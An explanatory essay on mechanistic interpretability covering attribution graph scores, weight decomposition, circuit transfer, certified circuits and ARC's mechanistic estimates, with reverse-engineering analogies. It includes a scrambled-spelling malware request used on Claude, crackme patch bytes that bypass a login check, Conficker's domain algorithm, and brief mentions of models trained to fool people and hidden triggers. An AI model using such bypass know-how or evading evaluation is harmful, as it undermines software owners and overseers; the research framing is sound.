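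To study a particular prompt, researchers add back whatever the features miss. If a value in an MLP's output is 10 and the features add up to 8.5, an error node supplies the remaining 1.5. The corrected version reproduces the model's output exactly, but it would do so however bad the features were, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. An attribution graph then shows how strongly the tokens, active features and error nodes contribute to each other and to the answer. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them, so an analyst who traces a path back to one has to stop there. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) warn in *circuit-tracer* that a graph may miss important mechanisms if much of its flow starts at error nodes.

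*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines the two scores that summarise this. The completeness score (unrelated to circuit completeness) averages the share of each node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, giving more weight to nodes that matter more for the answer. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to the prompt.

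Suppose a token activates feature A, which activates B, which activates C, which raises the answer's logit. If error nodes supply 10% of the input at each of these four steps, every node gets 90% of its input from known sources, so the completeness score is 0.9. But the replacement score is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, because the 90% shares multiply along the path. The two scores can therefore be far apart. In an example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, completeness is 0.80 and replacement is 0.61. Zhuo and colleagues reached averages of 0.902 and 0.617 on 100 prompts with Qwen3-8B-Base, and *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training these transcoders, reports about 0.95 and 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

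A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph made from all the model's own MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph is complete but no easier to understand than the model itself, like a C file that contains the original machine code as raw bytes. Having more active features can also raise the score. Of the transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues compared, the one with the worst reconstruction, which left 32% of the variation in MLP outputs unexplained, had the second-best replacement score. They attribute this to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 or fewer in the others.

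The averages also come from prompts on which the model behaves normally. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts for which the model's top prediction was the correct next token. Ameisen and colleagues tried a stranger input, a request for password-stealing malware written with scrambled capitals and spelling. The model refused, but almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the transcoder had seen little text like it. But it means the accounting can be worst on the kind of input safety researchers care about.

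The graphs can omit part of a mechanism without the omission showing up as error. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed, so even a graph with a perfect completeness score would include the information that attention moves but not why attention moves it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

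Readers also usually see a reduced version of the graph. For a prompt about an acronym, pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. The published diagrams show only some of the remaining nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour those nodes explain.

### Splitting up the weights

Error nodes are necessary because a transcoder replaces the network's calculation with a different kind of calculation. Another approach is to split the weights themselves into pieces that add up to the original weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method in which each piece has as many numbers as the whole network has weights. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) developed a version that takes less compute and tested it on toy models. Their version uses simpler pieces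 and trains a function to predict which ones matter on each input, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains.

Each of the simpler pieces reads one combination of inputs and writes one combination of outputs. Take a weight matrix that turns a and b into 3a + b and a + 3b. One piece could compute 2(a + b) and add it to both outputs. The other could compute a − b, add it to the first output and subtract it from the second. When a and b are both 5, a − b is 0, so an explanation of what the matrix does with that input can leave out the second piece.

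But the same matrix can also be divided so that one piece produces all of the first output and another all of the second, and these pieces also add up exactly. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the pieces are the network's real mechanisms. Decomposition methods are designed to find pieces that are seldom needed, so they would tend to select the first division if a and b were often equal. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, narrow the choice further by tying each piece to the features it reads or writes. They tested this on Qwen-3-8B, which has more than 100 times as many weights as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

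The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues covers only about 42% of the model's 67 million weights. It divides 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and on average 205 mattered at any one position in a text. The decomposition leaves out the embedding matrix, which holds about 39 million weights and converts tokens into the model's internal representation and back.

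A leftover piece for each matrix, the delta, makes the sum exact. Removing the deltas has little effect, raising the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.72. The loss rises much more, to 2.94, when the model uses only the pieces marked as important for the current input. The original model had already reached that loss after only 12% of its training compute.

Bushnaq and colleagues also require that removing the pieces marked as unimportant, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged. Only removing them all at once would be too easy a test, because someone could invent one piece for each training text that gives the right output for that text alone, plus a last piece that makes the total correct. Using only the matching piece would then reproduce the model perfectly on its training data, but the pieces would be a lookup table and reveal nothing about how the model works.

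The decomposition doesn't fully meet this requirement, because removing the wrong combination of pieces can severely degrade the output even if those pieces hardly matter on average. The researchers searched for the most damaging combination of removals with an optimisation procedure that could alter only unimportant pieces. After 20 steps, the KL divergence between the altered and original models' predictions was 0.83, and the altered model could still write partly sensible text. The divergence was 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320.

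In networks trained to have few connections, researchers can count the connections they have explained. For several circuits, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares the number of connections that the explanation covers with the total number attached to the same components. Each circuit took roughly a day of a researcher's time.

### Whether the remainder is noise

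Perhaps most of what these methods leave out is noise. Bushnaq and colleagues would like their decomposition to be more robust, but they argue that it need not survive every possible removal. A thorough search can find combinations of many small, accidental interactions between mechanisms that together change the output, although these combinations are extremely rare. Including all the interactions would make an explanation far longer and hardly any better at predicting the model's output. A result from Turner and colleagues supports this view, since deleting 70% of the connections in their tiny language model raised the loss by only 0.01 nats.

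The damaging combinations are also changes to the weights. Nobody has shown that ordinary text could have the same effect, so a divergence of 40 isn't evidence that the model contains a hidden behaviour.

A small increase in average loss doesn't rule out that an explanation fails badly on rare tokens. An increase of 0.01 nats could be spread evenly over all tokens, or it could come from an extra 10 nats on one token in a thousand. If the explanation failed that badly on only one token in a million, it would add just 0.00001 nats to the average, which is too little to notice.

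The size of the unexplained remainder is also a poor guide to its importance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that split a model's representations of concepts into two parts. The smaller part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept brought that concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, whereas swapping the much larger part did so in only 5%. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, which used proprietary models. Still, it is a reason not to treat "93% explained" as a measure of how much of the behaviour someone understands. The paper also notes that researchers use "dark matter" for unexplained variation in activations, for influence that passes through error nodes, and for prompts without a satisfying explanation. A percentage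 for one of these can't be used as a percentage for another.

Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear formula could predict about half of the remainder, the autoencoder's error, and more than 90% of its size from the original activation. Larger autoencoders also mostly did poorly on the same texts as smaller ones. Random noise wouldn't show these patterns. But predictable error need not come from a missing mechanism. An autoencoder that recovered every feature at 90% of its true strength would have perfectly predictable error containing nothing new. Shi and colleagues list this kind of shrinkage among the known causes of error.

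In md15, the important part of the remainder also looked like noise. IDA had classified the NOP as padding, and the hidden code changed the hash only on inputs that almost nobody would try. If an analyst had stopped that code from rewriting the MD5 function, only those inputs would have been affected, so the rewriting would have looked unimportant in an average over random inputs. The organisers' secret string was one of those rare inputs, so the team's explanation failed on the one input the team was looking for.

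This doesn't show that trained networks usually contain something similar. Somebody wrote md15 to mislead analysts, but training isn't designed to do that unless an adversary interferes with it. For claims about how a model usually behaves, it is reasonable to assume that most of the remainder is noise. But the faulty length calculation in Jane Street's network was an accident, so rare or overlooked inputs can matter even when nobody has planted anything.

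A claim about every input therefore needs a limit on what the unexplained parts could do in the worst case. If they can change a logit difference by at most 0.5 and the model favours its answer by 4, they can't change the answer. Alex used such limits when he worked out the range of values each node could take. Attribution graph scores are averages, so they don't provide a worst-case limit. The optimisation by Bushnaq and colleagues doesn't provide one either, because a longer or better search might find something worse.

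## Predicting behaviour on untried inputs

Nobody can account for every part of a large program or network, so analysts often test an explanation by using it to predict what will happen on inputs they haven't tried. An explanation may fit past results only because its author kept adjusting it. A correct prediction is stronger evidence because a single run could have proved it wrong. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Itay Yona advises analysts to try to break a program and to look for inputs that could distinguish between their hypotheses.

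### Skipping a check and generating valid serial numbers

A crackme is a small program written for others to reverse engineer, often with a serial number check to defeat. The crackme in aldeid's *Solution borismilner 4N006135 level3* adds up the numeric codes of the characters in a username and accepts the total as the password. For the username "aldeid" the codes are 97, 108, 100, 101, 105 and 100, so the password is 611.

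One of the two ways to defeat such a check is to edit the program. In aldeid's *Solution borismilner 4N006135*, the same kind of check ends with an instruction that compares the two numbers and another that jumps to the message "Nope, try again !" if they differ. Without the jump, the program accepts any password. Removing the jump requires knowing where the check is, but not how the program calculates the right number. A user of crackmes.one, a site for these puzzles, got past a login check by replacing six bytes with `B8 01 00 00 00 C3`, which makes a function return 1 and do nothing else. The program then accepted the login "anything" with the password "whatever". The same six bytes would have worked no matter what the real login was.

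The other way is to write a key generator, or keygen, which calculates a valid serial number for any username. aldeid's is a few lines of Python, and for the username "abcdefghij" it gives 1015. The explanation behind it also implies, for example, that the program should accept 611 for both "aldeid" and "dialed", because the two names have the same letters. If the check depended on the order of the letters, the program would almost certainly reject 611 for "dialed".

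The rules of crackmes.one reflect this difference. In its list of common questions, the site tells people not to edit the program ("Don't patch!") and asks for a keygen unless the puzzle's author allows edits. Even then, it warns, reviewers may reject a solution that consists only of an edit. The site's *Writeup Submission Rules* require the keygen to produce valid keys and the write-up to show other users how its author found the solution. To prevent success by guessing, the *Crackme Submission Rules* require that people be able to find the solution by reverse engineering, without trying an enormous number of possibilities.

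The written explanation is necessary because a working keygen doesn't always require understanding. *Hacker challenge* (a1k0n, 2009) points out that many programs calculate the valid key themselves and compare it with what the user typed, which can make a generator very easy to write. Someone could copy the whole routine into a new program without knowing what it does. A keygen also needs only one valid serial number per username, so it would still work if the program accepted a second, secret number for everyone. To test for that, an analyst would also have to predict which numbers the program rejects.

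### Listing Conficker's domains in advance

Malware analysts made such forecasts on a much larger scale with Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Infected machines looked for new instructions at internet domains. Defenders could have blocked a fixed set of domains, so the worm calculated a new list every day with a domain generation algorithm. The worm's author could run the same algorithm, register one of the domains and wait for infected machines to contact it.

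In *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran worked out from the machine code how the Conficker worm generates domain names. The worm gets the date from a well-known website, such as google.com, and uses it to seed a random number generator, which picks each name's length, letters and ending, such as .com or .org. The same date produces the same 250 names on every machine with the same version, although the names look random. Conficker A started looking up its names on 26 November 2008 and repeated this every three hours. Conficker B used different constants, so it generated different names, and it started looking them up on 1 January 2009.

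Porras and colleagues calculated the domain names for several months ahead, registered some of them and recorded which internet addresses contacted them. About 500,000 addresses a day contacted their Conficker A domains, and two to three times as many contacted their Conficker B domains. There are about 209 billion possible strings of eight letters, so nobody could have guessed the right names by luck.

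Some details didn't match at first. On a machine that the researchers had infected on purpose, lookups peaked every three hours, as expected, but at 500 instead of 250, because Windows tries a second lookup whenever the first one fails. A larger mismatch exposed a gap in what analysts knew about the worm. Each infected machine reported a counter which, according to the code, increased by one whenever that machine infected another. Adding up all the counters should have given the total number of infections. But for Conficker A, machines in Chile alone reported 68.7 million, more than 14 times the number of infected addresses the researchers had seen worldwide. They concluded that the worm probably let its copies infect the same machine again to distribute updates, and that the counter included these repeats.

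A precise account also shows which events should be impossible. On 27 December 2008, a Conficker A domain received two requests in Conficker B's format. Conficker A couldn't produce that format, and Conficker B used other domains and wasn't due to contact any until January. The two requests stood out among millions only because the researchers had a forecast to compare them with. Porras and colleagues inferred that someone had typed the requests by hand or was testing a program that combined the two versions, and that the requests might lead to whoever wrote the worm.

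A tiny rounding difference can make a copy of the algorithm fail. In *Know Your Enemy* (2009), Felix Leder and Tillmann Werner of the Honeynet Project, a security research group, describe rewriting the random number generator in C. One compiled version went wrong after a few hundred steps because its logarithm function rounded slightly differently from the one in Windows. That changed a single bit, and since each number depends on the one before, every later number was wrong. A name takes roughly ten steps, so the first few dozen names of the day would have been right, and a check of only ten would have missed the error.

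### The forecast for 1 April 2009

An informal alliance of companies and researchers used the lists to register or block each day's domain names before the worm's author could. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) recounts that on 4 March 2009 investigators discovered a new version, which Microsoft calls Conficker D and most others call C. They reverse-engineered it and found that from 1 April it would generate 50,000 names a day with 110 different endings. Leder and Werner calculated the names for April. Because many were as short as four letters, 150 to 200 a day belonged to existing websites.

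Before 1 April, Christopher Budd of Microsoft told InternetNews.com, in the published article *Conficker*, that infected machines would start using the new algorithm on that date. On the evening of 1 April, Prince (2009) reported in *Conficker's Big Day Passes Quietly, but Was It Really a Bust?* that the worm was generating and contacting names as expected, and that a security centre had counted 1.1 million infected computers making contact.

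Analysts knew the algorithm exactly but still couldn't predict which names a given machine would contact. Each machine contacted only 500 of the 50,000 names, and it picked them using details such as how long it had been switched on. If the author had registered a single name that the defenders had missed, each machine would have had a 1% chance of contacting it that day, so about 10,000 out of a million machines would have done so.

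The worm could also be updated without the domain list. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, notes that machines infected with the new version could pass code directly to each other. Some members of the alliance thought the 50,000 names were a distraction from this. On 7 April another version appeared and installed fake antivirus software on infected machines. The Rendon Group lists direct exchange between machines among that version's ways of spreading, but not the daily domains. Porras and colleagues published their analysis of the exchange system, *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (2009), that September. The forecast about domains was correct, but anyone who took it to cover everything the worm could do would have been wrong within a week.

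Analysts have since applied the method to many other kinds of malware. For *A Comprehensive Measurement Study of Domain Generating Malware* (2016), Plohmann, Yakdan and colleagues reimplemented the algorithms of 43 malware families and variants. According to DomainTools, which keeps domain registration records and employed one of the researchers, they generated all the possible names and used the company's records to find which ones had existed when the malware could have used them.

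### What makes a forecast count

A forecaster must commit to a forecast before seeing the result. For a network, this means writing down the expected output and the allowed error before running the input. Otherwise it is too easy to decide afterwards that a surprising output was roughly what the explanation implied. The result can be old, as it was for Plohmann and colleagues, as long as nobody has used it to adjust the explanation.

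The test should also use an input on which rival explanations disagree. For example, Porras and colleagues say that names in the first two versions of Conficker have 5 to 11 letters, whereas Leder and Werner say 8 to 11. The length is 8 plus the remainder when a random number is divided by 4, and in C a negative number can leave a negative remainder. Dividing −7 by 4 leaves −3, which would make a five-letter name. If half of the random numbers are negative, about 94 of each day's 250 names should have fewer than eight letters. If Leder and Werner are right, none should. A single seven-letter name on an infected machine's list would settle the question, but thousands of correct predictions about nine-letter names would not, because both descriptions allow them.

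Finally, the forecast should be more accurate than one made without looking inside the model. GPT-2 small preferred the correct name in 99.3% of the indirect object sentences that Wang and colleagues generated, so anyone could forecast its behaviour on those sentences with 99.3% accuracy by always predicting the correct name. Knowing the circuit could improve the forecast only on the other 0.7%, or on new kinds of sentence where the model fails more often.

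Malware domains can be detected quite well without knowing the algorithm that generates them. *Detecting Unknown DGAs without Context Information* (2022) evaluated 59,690 classifiers, which classify a domain by its name, on 94 families of domain-generating malware. When some families were left out of the training data, the best approach still detected them with high probability. This is useful against malware that nobody has analysed yet. But such a classifier can only classify names it is given, whereas someone who has recovered the algorithm can demonstrate understanding by listing next month's names today.

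### Testing circuits on other kinds of prompts

If a circuit is the mechanism for a task, it should still work on versions of the task that researchers didn't use to find it. Two papers from 2026 tested this and came to different conclusions.

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as indirect object sentences with two people and with three. They found a circuit for each variant using 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 new prompts from that variant and 200 from each comparable one. A circuit failed to transfer if, on the other variant, it was less faithful than that variant's own circuit by more than chance could explain. The table breaks the results down by task.

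| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, circuits for objects in boxes transferred less well and shared fewer edges the further apart the objects were in the list. Their overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions but 0.41 for the first and eighth. Rai and colleagues take these results as evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for prompts that people would call the same task.

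*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed only the words in its word-copying task. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training text, then extracted separate circuits for each band and for a mixed condition.

The circuits had different edges but transferred well. In the largest of the five Pythia models, they gave the right answer on 88% of prompts from their own condition and 86% from the others, and the gap was no more than about three percentage points in any model. The researchers also took the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits and added them to the edges that all the circuits shared. This raised the largest model's accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and 73.3 points on the other bands, while the same number of random edges added one point. Edges that looked specialised for rare words were therefore almost as useful for common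 ones. This is part of the evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the circuits share one mechanism.

These conclusions are compatible because the two papers changed the inputs in different ways. Replacing one word with another needn't change how a model copies a sequence, but adding a third person to a sentence could change the steps needed to find the right name. The last row of the table supports this explanation. Every circuit that Rai and colleagues found for completing a repeated sequence transferred, and that task is nearly the same as the one in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

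The number of shared edges doesn't show which conclusion applies. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.45 among the pairs in which neither circuit transferred. Circuits for different bands in the largest Pythia model overlapped less, 0.37 on average, yet performed the same function. The models and extraction methods differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are a good reason to test what circuits do before drawing conclusions from their structure.

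A transfer that fails in only one direction is also ambiguous. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. The researchers attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, but a size sufficient for an easy variant may leave out edges that a harder one needs. Most of their 86 one-way results could therefore come from a single mechanism whose circuit was cut too small for the harder prompts. The seven pairs in which both circuits failed are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Size explains them less well, because if size were the cause, the circuit from the harder variant should have worked on the easier one.

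Neither experiment required anyone to predict which circuits would transfer. Rai and colleagues came closer to a forecast when they sorted mixed prompts into groups by which edges mattered for each prompt, without using information about which variant a prompt came from. The sorting largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. They then extracted a new circuit from each group. These circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of the seven pairs, and less clearly in a fifth. Circuits from random groups did so in two of the seven. For the other pairs, sorting by edges wasn't consistently better than sorting at random. The method can therefore pick out some of the clearest differences, but it can't yet reliably forecast where a circuit will stop working.

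### Predicting a model's mistakes

For safety, the more important predictions are about the whole model, especially on inputs unlike those in its training or tests. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct. They first identified intermediate values that the model uses to solve a task. One method intervenes on the model to check whether it uses these values on a new input. The other trains a classifier to predict from the values whether the answer will be correct.

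In the indirect object task, for instance, the model must represent which name occurs twice. If that information is missing or wrong for an unusual sentence, the model will probably make a mistake, even if its output seems confident. On unfamiliar inputs, both methods predicted correctness better than methods based on internal features chosen without regard to their causal role. This comparison matters most because it shows that knowing what the model uses improves predictions more than access to its activations alone. Google DeepMind's disappointing results with classifiers built on sparse autoencoders had shown that such an improvement isn't guaranteed.

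Unlike the Conficker forecasts, these predictions require running the model on the input and reading its activations. They can be used to flag an answer as probably wrong before anyone has checked it, but they don't provide a list of the inputs on which the model will fail. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Sun (2025), who showed that a model generalises better when its circuit for a task stays stable across inputs. That stability helps predict how well a model will do overall, but not which answers will be wrong.

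An explanation is more useful if someone can use it to construct an input that causes a mistake. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) did this in *Activation Atlas*, which maps the visual features that the image classifier InceptionV1 associates with each category. They noticed that one of the features for "great white shark" resembled the stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the picture as a great white shark.

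Such an input is called an adversarial example. People usually find them by letting a program adjust an image until the classifier's answer changes, which doesn't require knowing why it changes. Here the researchers chose the baseball because of what they had seen inside the network. The result also counts against the rival explanation that the network recognised sharks only by their shape and surroundings, because a baseball shouldn't then have had this effect.

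One picture could still be a lucky choice. A stronger test would fix the baseball's size and position in advance, paste it into many whale photographs, and compare the results with those for other round objects. Someone who had only noticed that pasted objects confuse the classifier would expect an orange or a tennis ball to work about as well, whereas the explanation implies that the stitching matters. Similarly, someone who knows about the faulty length calculation in Jane Street's network can predict that it will compute the wrong hash for long inputs. Both predictions can be tested on any number of examples, but a guarantee for every input in a region requires a proof.

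## Proofs and estimates made from the weights

Testing a sample of inputs leaves others untested. A solver can sometimes prove that two ordinary programs agree on a whole range of inputs. A neural network is also a finite calculation, so similar proofs are possible for small networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) used them to find circuits that provably stay close to the full network throughout a region of inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a less strict goal that might suit larger models. It wants to deduce roughly how well a network performs from its weights, without a guarantee but also without relying on a sample of the network's outputs.

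### Circuits that come with a proof

The proofs come from verifiers, which are programs that take a network, a range of inputs and a description of an unwanted output, and try to prove that no input in the range produces that output. A verifier can do this by working out which values each neuron can take, as Alex did for Jane Street's network. For instance, if x lies between 0.2 and 0.4, ReLU(x − 0.5) must be 0. If a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, the verifier considers both cases or uses looser limits on the ReLU's output. People mostly use verifiers to show that small changes to a picture can't change how a network classifies it.

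A verifier handles one network, whereas a claim of faithfulness compares a network with a circuit. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the two into a larger network with a shared input, which they call a siamese encoding. One half is the original network. The other is a copy in which every part outside the circuit has a fixed value, such as zero. The verifier looks for an input on which the two halves give outputs that differ by more than a tolerance δ. If it proves that there is none, then

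‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z in the region, where f_C(z) is the circuit's output and f_G(z) the network's.

Suppose a network outputs 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.9), and the circuit keeps only the first term. For x between 0 and 1, the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance of 0.05 only when x is above 0.95. Ten random inputs from this range would all miss the failure about 60% of the time, but a verifier would find it.

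A second encoding addresses the choice of replacement values, which strongly affected the score of the indirect object circuit. The circuit runs on a chosen picture, while the parts outside it take the values they have when the full network runs on another input from the region. The verifier checks that the circuit's output stays close to the full network's output on the chosen picture, whichever input in the region supplies the replacement values. The result no longer depends on one arbitrary replacement, though it still depends on the region.

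The experiments used networks that classify handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, and a network for TaxiNet, a set of runway images. A search started from the full network and tried removing one part at a time. One version kept a removal if the circuit still matched the network on sampled inputs, and the other kept it only if the verifier proved a match throughout the region. Each version produced 100 circuits, one for each batch of images.

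| Images | Circuits found by sampling that were robust across the region | Average time, sampling | Average time, certified | Average parts, sampling | Average parts, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 |
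| Runways (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 |

All the certified circuits were robust by construction, because the search made only removals that passed the verifier. The more informative results are that most circuits found by sampling were not robust, and that robust circuits needed only 2% to 26% more parts. The certified search took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long as sampling. In the test of replacement values, 33% to 63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation were robust.

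Each certificate covers only small neighbourhoods around particular images, so a circuit certified for one photograph of a lorry could still fail on another. Verifiers also can't yet handle the largest models, which Hadad and colleagues acknowledge as the main limit of their method.

### Four kinds of minimality

A circuit that contains the whole network is easy to certify as faithful, so the circuit's size matters too. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four ways a circuit can be minimal and illustrate them with a network of six parts. The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and combines the outputs of its parts by XOR.

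- v₁ outputs x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂.
- v₆ outputs x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0.

Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here only if it outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs.

| Kind | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks it | All six parts |
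| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or combination of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The full network is quasi-minimal because it fails without v₁, even though v₆ does nothing. The second example, the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃, shows that removing parts one at a time can miss a smaller circuit that works. Without v₂, the circuit outputs x₂ XOR x₁, which is wrong, and the same happens without v₃, so both parts look necessary. But removing both leaves v₁, which gives the right output on every input. The minimality test that Wang and colleagues used would also accept all three parts.

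A single pass that tries to remove each part in turn can end with a circuit that is not subset-minimal, because adding a part can break a faithful circuit. For example, adding v₂ to v₁, which is right alone, gives a wrong circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, adding parts never breaks a faithful circuit if faithfulness requires passing both of their robustness tests and the replacement values come from a region at least as large as the input region. With this stricter test of faithfulness, the single pass always ends with a subset-minimal circuit, which is a stronger kind of minimality than it otherwise guarantees.

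Finding the smallest faithful circuit takes more work. The method looks for small sets of parts such that every faithful circuit must include at least one part from each set. The smallest selection of parts that meets this requirement gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. Some of the circuits found by the simpler search were exactly that size.

Even requiring subset-minimality can leave more than one explanation. In the six-part network, v₁ is a subset-minimal circuit, and so is any pair made from one of v₂ and v₃ and one of v₄ and v₅. All five circuits are provably right on every input, and v₁ shares no parts with the other four. Méloux and colleagues found the same ambiguity with sampled and exhaustive tests, and proving that the circuits are right doesn't remove it.

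### Compact proofs

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proposed using the length of a proof to measure understanding. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a list and tried to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running a transformer on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. Someone who does no calculation can prove only that the accuracy is at least 0%.

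Understanding the mechanism helps between these extremes. If an attention head picks out the larger of any two numbers, an analyst might check this for all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs and use those checks to derive a result for all the lists. The better the description fits the network, the less error the proof has to allow for, and the closer the proved bound comes to the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful descriptions gave tighter bounds.

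Their main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights. A proof has to assume that these all push towards a wrong answer at once. If 100 irregularities can each change a logit by up to 0.1, the proof must allow for a change of 10. But if each change is as likely to be positive as negative, independently of the others, the total will rarely exceed 2. Larger networks have many more irregularities, so the bound can become useless even when the description is still correct.

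### Estimates that don't trust the sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) seeks estimates rather than worst-case guarantees. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows deductively from the network's structure. Sampling instead relies on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account of the Alignment Research Center's programme by one of its researchers, illustrates the difference with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The number 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it has three prime factors and scores −1. The problem is to find the average score.

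Suppose someone works out 100 scores, and 60 are +1 and 40 are −1. The total is 20, so sampling gives an average of 0.2. A mechanistic estimator starts from the argument that there is no apparent reason for +1 to be more common than −1, or for one number's score to indicate another's. It therefore counts every unchecked score as 0, which gives an average of 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. The true average is very close to 0. The estimator could use 100 numbers chosen at random, but it can't treat them as typical of the rest.

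The argument assumes that the scores are independent in a particular way. Nobody has proved this, and if it is false, the estimate could be far off. ARC conjectures that such a failure always has a reason, which someone could state and give to the estimator as advice. Because this conjecture is unproven, a mechanistic estimate has far less authority than a proof.

An estimate made from the weights could give a figure for events too rare to sample. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need around 10¹⁸ runs to see a single case. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each chance separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. But if they are wrong about the structure, and a hidden trigger can switch on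 all three conditions together, the estimate will be far too low.

Mechanistic estimates still need a description of the inputs, because a model's weights don't show, for example, how many people will ask it for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn that description from samples. It reasons that training has optimised the network to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but that nothing has optimised the inputs in this way. This reasoning is less convincing when an attacker chooses the inputs.

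### A network with ten parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC regards an explanation of such a network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, and offers the collection as a test for anyone trying to understand networks completely. The networks ARC has studied longest take in a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

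The smallest of these networks reads two numbers, a and then b, so it has to give the position of the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons and ten weights. ARC built a perfect version by hand, which is easier to follow. After the hand-built network reads a, its neurons hold ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a). After it reads b, they hold ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b). The logit for the first position is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the logit for the second position is the negative of that. With a = 3 and b = 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0 and the logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly selects the first position.

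The trained network's weights have the same signs as these but slightly different sizes. As a result, the logit for the second position minus the logit for the first has the form

Δ = pa − qb

where p and q are positive and depend on which neurons are active. This difference should be positive when a is larger than b, and negative when b is larger. There are six cases. For each sign of a, the first neuron alone, the second alone or both can be active at the end.

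When only one neuron is active, Δ always has the right sign. In one of these four cases, for instance, a is positive, b is larger than a, and p is smaller than q, so pa is less than qb. In the other two cases, which include the inputs where a and b are nearly equal, the network is always right only if p equals q. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). If p is 1.0005 and q is 1, the inputs 1.0000 and 1.0002 give Δ = +0.0003, so the network wrongly picks the second number.

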